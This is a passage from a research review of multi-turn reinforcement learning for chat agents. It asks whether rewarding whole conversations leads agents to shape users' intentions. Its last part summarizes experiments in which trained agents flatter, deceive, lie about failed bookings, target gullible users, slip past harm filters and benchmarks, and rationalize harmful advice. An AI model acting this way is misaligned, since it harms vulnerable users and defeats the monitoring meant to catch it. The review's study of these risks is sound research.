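$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid h)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid h)}\right]\approx R-R'.$$

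If the first conversation scores 0.7 higher and $\eta=1$, training aims to double the odds of the first reply relative to the second, since $e^{0.7}\approx 2$. The score difference from a single pair of endings is noisy, because a good reply may happen to meet an awkward user, but it is correct on average.

The agent in the main experiment was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model played the user. GPT-4 then compared each trained agent's replies with those of the starting model over five turns, on 500 test prompts. The comparison agents make this experiment especially useful, because they vary the history's author and the horizon separately. These are the results for the agents that share REFUEL's type of update:

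| Who wrote the history in training | Which replies earn reward | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The last reply only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| The agent itself | The last reply only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Recorded data | A reply at any turn, by how the conversation ends | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The agent itself (REFUEL) | A reply at any turn, by how the conversation ends | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

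Letting the agent write its own history and lengthening the horizon each raised the win rate by an average of 2.7 points, and doing both raised it by 5.1. By the fifth turn, the history mattered more than the horizon. Training the agent on its own conversations added 9.4 points with no change in horizon, and lengthening the horizon as well added only 0.8 more. With 500 prompts, the sampling error on a single win rate is about 4 points either way, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

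Even this comparison isn't quite matched, because the agents rewarded for the last reply are also trained only on last replies, while REFUEL trains on replies at every turn. Gao and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the reward horizon, which would have required training an agent on every turn while rewarding each reply only by its own score.

In their second experiment, the user's questions come from recorded dialogues in a fixed order, so nothing the agent writes can change the next question. Its early replies still affect its later ones. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on one dataset and 79.6% on another, against 80.2% and 73.4% for the agent that wrote its own history but was rewarded only for the last reply. The gains of 2.6 and 6.2 points came from a longer horizon (and practice at more turns) with a user the agent could not influence. Early replies may have been a better basis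 for the later ones. An improvement in a trajectory-trained agent's helpfulness is therefore not enough to show that it has learned to steer users.

A long horizon can also hurt performance when the rest of the set-up is wrong. On the second dataset, the agent that combined a long horizon with recorded histories won only 34.4% of its comparisons.

### How much depends on the simulated user

In the 2024 experiments, one language model simulated the user throughout. In 2026, Suh and colleagues varied the user simulator and compared the results with those of the reply-trained agent mentioned earlier, which learned from recorded conversations. They started with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the conversations had at most five turns.

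Suh and colleagues built four user simulators from one 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest is the model instructed to play a user with a certain goal. The second opens with a real person's first message and role-plays the rest, and the third adds a personality, such as impatience or a habit of asking side questions. They fine-tuned the fourth to imitate people, using the users' messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models.

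Two judge models scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the agent met the user's goal, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. The simulated users gave no ratings, so pleasing them did not directly raise an agent's score.

The first test, WildBench, contains 1,024 recorded conversations. For each one, the agent reads everything up to the user's last message and writes one reply, which three other judge models check against a list of about eleven requirements. The agent whose reply meets more requirements wins the comparison. In the second test, each agent talks live with a simulator and is scored out of 100. The live results below come from a fifth simulator, fine-tuned on newer conversations, that none of the agents had trained with.

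| Agent | WildBench requirements met | Reply-trained agent's win rate against it | Live score with the unfamiliar simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | 67.9% | 61.1 |
| Trained with plain role-play | 53.6% | 63.0% | 73.0 |
| Trained with role-play from a real first message | 56.6% | 57.3% | 74.7 |
| Trained with role-play and personalities | 57.7% | 57.9% | 76.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 49.3% | 82.8 |
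| Reply-trained | 61.0% | – | 80.9 |

On WildBench, the reply-trained agent beat every agent trained with a role-playing user. It tied with the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The reply-trained agent was slightly behind that agent in live conversation with all five simulators, by 0.9 to 2.2 points.

WildBench favours reply training, as Suh and colleagues point out. The agent reads a recorded history and writes one new reply, which is what the reply-trained agent practised. Because someone else has already written the earlier replies, an agent gets no benefit from being good at using early replies to improve later ones, for example by asking the right question on the first turn.

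The live test slightly favors the trajectory-trained agents instead. Its judges score whole conversations, and these agents were also rewarded for whole conversations, while the reply-trained agent was rewarded for single replies. Each kind of agent therefore did best, or at least tied, on the test that resembled its own training. I would not read much into a two-point gap in either direction, particularly since the choice of simulator changed the trajectory-trained agents' scores by almost ten points.

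The tie on WildBench may also be due to the simulator's small size. When Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter simulator in the same way, the agent trained with it met 64.8% of the requirements, compared with 61.0% for the reply-trained agent. Larger role-playing simulators brought no significant improvement. In these experiments, the benefit of trajectory training depends on how closely the simulator resembles real users, and it can be negative with a poor simulator.

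The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play also depended on the task. It was largest in creative writing, where the agent trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues think this is because success in open-ended tasks depends more on adapting to what the user wants as the conversation develops.

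They then ran a study with 283 people, who each worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns. Two anonymous agents answered every message side by side, and the participant picked the better reply. People preferred the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the starting model 58.1% of the time, and to the agent trained with plain role-play 57.3% of the time. The role-play agent was level with the starting model, at 50.6%. The study didn't include the reply-trained agent, so it can't show which kind of training people prefer.

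Adding it would have answered that question but not the question about influence. After each choice, the conversation continued from the reply the participant had picked, so both agents shared one history. If one agent's second reply had made a participant more trusting, the other agent would have benefited just as much on the third turn.

Suh and colleagues warn that as an agent changes during training, it may steer conversations toward situations the simulator never learned about, and then exploit the simulator's unrealistic reactions. They suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a turn or two, but this would also shorten the horizon and might stop the agent from learning to ask useful questions. A later paper, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also tested its trajectory-trained assistants on WildBench, which measures one reply at a time.

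### Good replies and good conversations

Optimizing the ratings of single replies can lower satisfaction with the whole conversation. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) reports this result from simulated five-turn conversations with two kinds of user: a child who wants to avoid harmful content and an expert who wants accurate answers. One model played the user and rated each reply, and a larger one judged whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Satisfaction could fall because some harmful replies were acceptable individually but made the conversation as a whole worse.

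The remedy was a small network that used a description of the user to choose one of two settings for the agent. One setting put 80% of the weight on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, and the other reversed those weights. Choosing the setting based on whole-conversation satisfaction gave the best results. But the network made only one choice per conversation and didn't plan individual replies. It also adapted to the user, unlike the agents it beat, so the gain reflects both personalization and a longer-term objective. The conflict between the two scores is the useful finding for this report's question.

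Multi-turn training helps less in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The single-turn version got one attempt per problem, while the multi-turn versions got a fixed message after each wrong answer telling them to reflect and try again.

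When the test allowed eight attempts within one conversation, both kinds of model did about equally well. The multi-turn models did worse when the eight attempts were separate, with no memory of earlier failures. The researchers tested at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely words, so the eight separate attempts should have been nearly identical and the result close to first-try accuracy. Two of the three multi-turn versions received the same reward for a correct answer on the eighth attempt as on the first. The third received $1/\log_2(t+1)$ for a correct answer on attempt $t$, which is 1 for the first attempt, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. That version lost much less first-try ability, which suggests that the reward schedule caused much of the loss.

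*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion, with a gain of over 8% at peak performance. But that figure comes from comparing two five-turn training set-ups, one with explicit feedback and one without, so it measures the value of the feedback, not of the extra turns. We can learn little about people from either experiment, because the "user" was a stock message with no mood or opinion to change.

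### Rewarding the user's next reaction

A reward at the end of a conversation gives every reply the same credit, including mistakes the agent later repaired. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, also assign credit based on how the user responds to what the agent has just done. They trained customer-service agents that talk with a simulated user and operate tools such as a booking system. At the end of each conversation, a program gives a reward of 1 if the database is in the correct state and 0 if it is not.

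With each message, the simulator also produces a private label for what the user is doing. Confirming, finishing the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1. A vague message counts as 0. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing one's mind counts as −1. The algorithm compares these values across several attempts at the same task and adds half the resulting credit to the credit for the final outcome:

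$$A_{\text{total}}=A_{\text{outcome}}+0.5\,A_{\text{reaction}}.$$

Credit for the user's reaction goes only to the agent's work since the previous user message. Both agents in the comparison were trained on whole conversations, with the same starting model, simulator and outcome reward. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a short-horizon reward to a long-horizon one, with unusually good controls.

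Across nine sets of tasks and three training runs, the reaction credit raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Most of the improvement came from telecom support, where users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message is good evidence of whether the last instruction worked. The larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one set of telecom tasks, but success rates fell on some retail tasks.

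In a separate single run with the smaller model, either assigning each reaction to the wrong stretch of the conversation or randomizing whether reactions counted as good or bad removed the gain. The reactions evidently carried information about the agent's work. *MIMESIS* uses a related signal, turning its simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies.

This reward also gives the agent a reason to influence the user. The agent receives less reward when the user challenges it or has second thoughts, even if the user is right to do so. It could increase its reward by doing better work, or by sounding so sure that the user doesn't object. Zhao and colleagues found that favourable reactions rose from 70% in the first 40 training steps to 83% in the last 40. The higher success rates suggest that better service explains at least part of the rise, and the researchers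 kept the weight on reactions low to limit reward gaming. But we can't tell from a count of favourable reactions whether users were satisfied or had stopped checking. Comparing how often users challenged each agent when it was wrong would help to show which was happening.

### Whether the user changed

That rise in favourable reactions is the closest these experiments come to measuring a change in the user, though the user was a language model. The other scores rate the agent's work by which lesson a judge preferred, how many requirements a reply met, or whether a sum was right. Even in Education Dialogue, where the aim is to change what a student knows, the judge's instructions stress qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic".

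The judges in Suh and colleagues' experiment saw a summary of the user's goal, which stayed the same throughout the conversation. An agent could lose points for failing to serve the original goal whether it talked someone out of a good plan or a bad one. The score wouldn't distinguish between the two cases, or show that the person had changed plans. The study's 283 participants reported which of two replies they liked better, but they didn't report what they thought of their topic, or how far they trusted the agents, before and after the conversation.

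## How conversation-level training changes clarifying questions

Training an agent on single replies tends to favour guessing over asking a clarifying question, as in the earlier example of the slow program. Basing the reward on later turns too can reverse this. Clarifying questions can also influence users, because people often start with only a rough idea of what they want, and the wording of a question can affect how they fill in the rest.

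### Crediting a question with its results

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that chatbots ask too few questions because raters judge only the next reply. If a user asks about "football", a full answer about one sport looks better to a rater than a question about which sport the user means, even though many users mean the other one.

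Their remedy was to continue the conversation before ranking the candidate replies. They used real search queries for which several people had found different correct answers, and scored each candidate question in three steps:

1. For each correct answer, a simulated user who wants that answer responds to the question.
2. A second model answers the original query in light of the response.
3. The question's score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they wanted.

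Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of the same model on the same pairs of questions. For some copies, they ranked the questions in each pair by these later results. For others, they ranked them with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Every copy always asked a question, so the experiment tests which questions they learned to ask. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of expected answers a system found with the share of its answers that were right.

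| Model | Before preference training | Questions ranked by single-reply reward model | Questions ranked by later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma (7B) | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead came with a gain of 4.4 to 5.6 points. But the score based on later results used the known correct answers, which the reward model did not have access to, so part of the gain may come from better information rather than from looking further ahead.

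Another version could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, training on later results raised the share of queries on which it asked a question from 12% to 56%, even though ties went to the direct answer. Its choices agreed with human judgements of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected by chance. It was better at recognizing when its own direct answer would have been right.

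Clarifying questions also raised scores on queries with only one correct answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they help models recover correct answers in general. The scores may also have risen because the simulated user already knows the answer and can give hints. The researchers discarded responses that contained the answer itself, but a real person who asks who won a match can't give hints either.

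### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, applied the same idea to longer tasks: writing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. They score a reply $m$, given the history $h$ and the user's goal $g$, with a multiturn-aware reward:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\mid h,m)}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big].$$

Here $f$ is a possible continuation of the conversation. A window $w$ limits how many further turns it can contain, so $w$ is the reward horizon. In practice, the agent and a simulated user continue the conversation three times from the same reply, and the reward is the average score of the three versions. Wu and colleagues call this forward sampling. The score of one version is

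$$R^* = \underbrace{S(\text{result},\,y_g)}_{\text{task}}\;-\;\underbrace{\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)}_{\text{length}}\;+\;\underbrace{R_{\text{LLM}}}_{\text{interactivity}}.$$

The task term compares the result with a reference $y_g$. For documents it is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the text shares with a target article. For code it depends on passing tests, and for mathematics on the final answer. The length term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write. For documents, $\lambda=0.0001$, so 2,000 tokens incur a penalty of 0.2. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is five times larger, so the same length incurs the maximum penalty of 1.

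A judge model scores the interactivity term from 0 to 1. Under its instructions, only an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets the top rating. An agent can therefore be rewarded for asking a question as well as for the better result the question leads to, and only the reward for the result requires a long horizon.

One of the paper's examples shows how counting simulated future turns changes the ranking of two replies. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately but also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks which tool and settings the user prefers. A judge of single-reply helpfulness favours the code. Both replies score zero on the task term, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Adding the terms for length and interactivity puts the question slightly ahead.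 When the score includes two or three future turns, the question is far ahead, because the simulated conversation reaches a correct program.

To test the effect of the window on the document task, Wu and colleagues trained versions with $w=0$, 1, 2 and 3 using the same three-part score. They also trained one version using only immediate helpfulness and another using only immediate task success. The versions with future turns produced documents closer to the target, used fewer tokens and scored higher on interactivity than the versions with immediate rewards. Wider windows generally helped more but took more computation to simulate, so Wu and colleagues chose $w=2$ for the main experiments.

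This is a direct test of the reward horizon, and it is closer to a matched comparison than the helpfulness experiments of Gao and colleagues or Suh and colleagues. But it couldn't reveal a change in what users want, because the simulated user's goal stayed the same however the agent phrased its questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user and received a goal document, with instructions to start with vague requests and then work towards that goal.

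In the main simulated tests, Wu and colleagues compared CollabLLM with its starting model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and with the same model given a prompt telling it to ask questions. These are the results for the version of CollabLLM that kept generating new conversations during training:

| Measure | Starting model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document similarity (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
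| Code that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, code | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report average improvements of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the best baseline. These are relative gains, so the rise from 12.5% to 16.5% in mathematics counts as 32%. The largest gains are in interactivity, which training rewarded directly.

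CollabLLM's tendency to ask clarifying questions carried over to a new task. After training only on code, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions about short stories, compared with 16% for the starting model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the starting model.

A later reproduction found smaller benefits. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used conversations prepared in advance to train a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with an offline version of CollabLLM's method. Document similarity rose from 32.2 to 33.1, within the variation between runs, and mathematics accuracy stayed at 82.3%.

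When Wang and colleagues instead trained the agent in live conversation with an ordinary prompted user simulator, document similarity fell to 26.1 and conversations grew from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens, although mathematics accuracy improved. They attribute the worse results to simulators that accept bad work or give away parts of the correct answer. An agent trained with such a simulator might learn to ask for the finished document, which a real user doesn't have. Training the simulator on example conversations raised similarity to 34.6, but a larger language model, not a person, had played the user in those examples.

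### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three agents. Participants exchanged at least eight messages with the agent and rated the interaction every three turns and the document at the end. The paper reports that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% relative to the starting model.

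The 17.6% satisfaction figure appears to be a gap of 17.6 percentage points in top ratings, rather than a 17.6% higher average. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of people rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% with the starting model. Microsoft's article *CollabLLM* gives the average advantage over the best baseline as 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction. Participants also finished 129 seconds sooner.

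Microsoft describes the main baseline as a model trained with single-turn rewards. This can refer only to Llama's earlier training, because Wu and colleagues did not fine-tune it on the document task with immediate rewards. CollabLLM was trained with rewards that took later turns into account, but it had also practised the task, talked with the simulator and earned rewards for interactivity. Any of these differences could have produced its higher ratings.

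The other baseline was the starting model with a prompt to ask questions. Its ratings rose over the conversation, as CollabLLM's did, while those of the unprompted model fell between turns 6 and 9. Some of the benefit may therefore come from asking questions, which needs no long-horizon training. However, the prompted model asked more unnecessary questions, and people spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted model. The $w=0$ agent from the simulated experiment would have been the right comparison for testing the effect of the horizon, but the human study didn't include it.

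### Bringing out an intent or changing it

One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". A good editor does that too, but it means some of the ideas in the final document started with the agent.

A question elicits an intent when it brings out something the user already wants, and shapes the intent when its wording changes what the user wants. The boundary isn't sharp, because someone with only a vague plan has to form preferences while answering. One test is to reword the question without changing its subject. The question was mostly eliciting if the user gives much the same answer, but if the answer changes with the wording, the question helped to create the preference. This may be welcome, for example when a question reminds a job applicant of a relevant achievement.

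Research on clarifying questions usually leaves out shaping, the possibility that a question changes the preference it asks about. None of the following three designs allows for it. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) represents a user's preferences as a fixed list of yes-or-no features. The agent asks about some features and guesses the others, and the user's benefit depends on the number of questions and how closely the result matches the list. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start from a complete user profile, remove answers and train a model to recover them by asking. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), simulated users do change their goals, but on a schedule the experimenters set in advance.

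There is good evidence that questions can change people's memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of a robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. People who answered the questions in a survey later reported 21.6% of the possible false memories, compared with 10.8% in a control group that skipped the questions. When a chatbot asked the same questions and then praised and elaborated on the answers, the figure was 36.4%, and a week later it was 36.8%.

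Those questions were deliberately misleading, and a false memory is different from a changed preference. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) tested whether ordinary questions change preferences. It compared the later judgements of people interviewed by a language model with those of people who had written down their own preferences, and found no shift. This is reassuring about the average effect, but the experiment compared the groups' overall distributions of judgements, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. It also didn't compare agents with different training horizons.

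### Two questions and two blog posts

Suppose a user wants help with a blog post about moving from a city to a village three years ago. Before the conversation, they write in private notes that the rent is half what it was, friends rarely visit, and the user isn't sure the move was worth it.

One agent asks, "What would you tell a friend who was thinking of doing the same?" The user answers that the friend should do the sums but also spend a January there first, because it gets lonely. The final post is mixed and warns readers about isolation.

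Another agent asks, "Should the post focus on the money you've saved or the slower pace of life?" The user chooses the money, and the final post is a cheerful guide to halving your rent that leaves out the loneliness. The agent said nothing false, but its question assumed that the post would be favourable, and the user accepted that assumption.

The user might rate both posts 9 out of 10. The second post may take less time, since choosing between two options is easier than composing an answer. An interactivity judge could give both agents full marks for asking a relevant question. The second agent could therefore match or beat the first on all three measures, even though only the first post reflects the notes. An agent rewarded for looking interactive might also learn to game the reward by asking too many questions or offering too many options.

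CollabLLM's training would do little to discourage the second question. Its simulated user has the goal document, so if that document is a mixed account, the user can reply that the post should cover the loneliness too. The conversation then ends with much the same document, and the agent loses only the token penalty for the correction, which is 0.01 for 100 tokens. A real user has no finished document to consult and may never make that correction.

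The task term removes one incentive to shape the user, because the reference document is fixed and the agent can't increase its reward by making the user want something easier to write. Other trajectory training lacks this protection. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, assistants that learned from the simulated user's reactions outperformed those that learned from an outside judge, and took less computation to train. But an agent trained this way can increase its reward by steering the user towards a document that is easy to deliver and pleasant to receive.

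### Measuring what happened to the intent

An experiment with 180 people shows that satisfaction and time can be misleading. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave participants everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would arrive after the deadline.

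| Outcome | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were happier and faster, as in the CollabLLM study, but they also accepted more mistakes. They accepted 60% of mistaken recommendations unchanged when a question had covered the part of the decision with the mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. The questions were reasonable, and the recommendations followed people's answers. The conversation changed how carefully people checked, but Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of receiving a more personal recommendation.

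Writers may also be satisfied with text that differs from what they meant to say. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people without access, but felt the essays were less in their own voice. Their share of neutral essays was also 68.9% higher. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

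Asking writers whether they felt influenced may not reveal influence either. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written with an opinionated autocomplete tool and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Writers felt fully in control, yet topics the tool suggested were more likely to appear in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers accepted directly. The options in a clarifying question could influence users the same way.

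A better measure would compare the final document with what the user planned to write, as recorded beforehand. Wu and colleagues already collected suitable material by having participants answer at least six questions about their plans. The agent never saw the answers, and they report no comparison between the answers and the finished documents. Raters who didn't know which agent had helped could mark each planned point as kept, dropped or contradicted, and check whether the user or the agent had first raised each new point.

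People also change their plans for good reasons, so the useful measure is the difference between agents. If documents written with a $w=2$ agent contradicted 20% of the planned points, compared with 12% for an otherwise identical $w=0$ agent, the longer horizon would account for the 8-point difference, within sampling error.

Abdulhai and colleagues used revisions made without a model as another baseline. They took 86 essays from 2021, each with expert feedback and the writer's own revision, and had language models revise the same first drafts. The models changed the meaning more than the writers did, and in a common direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar.

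An experimenter could test the questions themselves by randomly assigning the two wordings from the blog post example to users with similar notes. If the questions only elicited intentions, the two groups' posts should differ no more than chance would allow. The experimenter could also show users their notes and post a week later and ask which is closer to what they want to say. That could identify users who had merely gone along with the agent, but users whose opinions had really changed would choose the post, so the experimenter would still need to compare the two wordings.

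## Training experiments that look for manipulation

Several research groups have trained agents to see whether they learn to manipulate users when doing so raises their reward. The agents often did, even when each conversation contained only one reply, so an agent doesn't need a long reward horizon to learn manipulation. The evidence is much less clear on whether a longer horizon makes the problem worse. In the first of these studies, training over long conversations was too unstable to answer the question. In a later comparison, agents trained with a longer horizon kept users talking for longer, but the study didn't test whether the agents had misled them.

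### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could go wrong if developers trained chatbots on users' own reactions, as some companies already do, instead of on the judgements of paid annotators. They started from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training. Each round of their training had four steps:

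1. The agent talks with simulated users, starting from situations it has not met before.
2. A language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers average the ratings in each conversation, then treat the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. The algorithm makes the agent's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely.

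The fourth step uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

The averaging in the third step determines the reward horizon. If a conversation has only one reply, that reply's own rating decides its label, and the agent is reply-trained. If it has two, the first reply also gets credit for the rating of the second. That is trajectory training with the shortest possible horizon. (Another appendix describes the score as a sum. A sum and an average rank conversations of equal length identically, but a sum would also reward keeping the user talking.)

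The researchers built four kinds of environment, two with one reply per conversation and two with two:

| Environment | Replies | Situation | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | The user describes a destructive urge, such as gambling, and wants support for it | To encourage the urge |
| Political questions | 1 | The user asks about a politicized topic and reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |
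| Booking assistance | 2 | The user wants to book something, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | 2 | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |

In one therapy talk conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction asks for permission to take medication from work and sell it. The trained agent calls the plan clever and advises her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody notices.

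In these first experiments, harmful replies received higher rewards because every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. It was still surprising that training led to such replies, because the starting model behaved almost entirely properly, apart from some of its action advice, and the method only tries out replies that the model happens to produce at random. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and kept getting worse. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version.

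The two one-reply environments show that training on single replies can produce very harmful advice. An agent that encourages the pharmacist gains nothing from what she does next, because the conversation ends there. It has learned to please the person rating it.

### Picking out the users who reward it

Most people with an addiction would not thank a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of users. Some rewarded such encouragement, and notes given to the agent described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The others preferred sound advice, and the notes described them as independent.

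When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the agent still learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This policy gets higher ratings than treating everyone alike, because both groups rate it highly. It is also harder for a developer to notice, since a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with these exploitable users.

A follow-up experiment used notes that didn't mention gullibility. Half the users were exploitable, and the notes distinguished them from the others only by whether they liked red or blue. The agent learned to use the colour to tell the groups apart, and it picked up the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described users as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful, which slows its discovery of replies that exploit the user.

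### What a longer conversation added

Two of the follow-up experiments removed the notes, so the agent had to infer from the conversation whether a user was exploitable. In the first, the two groups' opening messages differed only slightly. The agent struggled to tell the groups apart in one-turn conversations but did so easily in two-turn conversations. In the second, the opening messages were identical, so the agent could distinguish users only by their later behaviour. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

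This shows that longer conversations can make targeting easier, but the reward horizon may have little to do with it. By the second turn, the agent has seen how the user responded to its first reply. A reply-trained agent would have the same information if it read that exchange in its history. The longer horizon gives a further advantage if the agent also learns to use its first reply as a probe, for example by mentioning the pleasures of gambling to see how the user reacts. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages.

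Action advice comes closer to showing steering across turns. After the agent's first reply, the simulator estimates how likely the user is to take the harmful action, then uses that probability to randomly decide whether they do. A user who takes the action has a good experience and tends to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The agent can therefore raise the second rating by using its first reply to influence what the user does, as in the earlier business plan example. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action.

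Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to turn out so well. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because users may have liked the encouragement as soon as they read it. In booking assistance, the immediate reward was clearly enough, because users are pleased as soon as they hear that the booking succeeded, and the conversation ends before they get to the airport.

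Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps in exploratory runs, but found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and conclude that their method was not a good enough optimizer over that many steps. If they are right, the runs can't show whether long-term strategies would have been manipulative, because the agents failed to learn them. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves, other things being equal, but have no result to support this.

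### Safeguards that worked only in part

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the reward while preventing the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training, which wasn't particularly effective even when that data made up as much as 75% of the total.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case. In booking assistance, the agent stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to raise doubts about whether the user should book at all, for example because of the weather in New York. The filter had access to the tool's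 error messages, and its instructions included hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still missed much of this manipulation.

Filtering failed for different reasons in different environments. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, and the agent learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that remained. In booking assistance and action advice, the filter let many manipulative conversations through because each one looked reasonable.

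Standard benchmarks did little to reveal the trained agents' harmful behavior. One sycophancy test adds a remark such as "I think the answer is..." to a quiz question and checks whether the model's accuracy changes. Another checks whether the model praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. A toxicity test has the model complete sentences and scores the results for offensive language. The agents' scores often hardly changed, even when every user in training rewarded harm. The agent that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the starting model. Safety data improved some agents' scores on these tests but did not make them much less harmful in therapy conversations.

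The harmful behaviour spread easily to new topics, and sometimes to new kinds of task. For instance, an agent trained on action advice lied about bookings. Unfamiliar situations therefore don't fully explain why the benchmarks missed the problem. The test prompts also included nobody like the pharmacist, whose message shows the agent what she wants to hear.

The agent's stated reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy agent reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Training had never directly rewarded these explanations. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and caution that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

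### A counselling agent trained both ways

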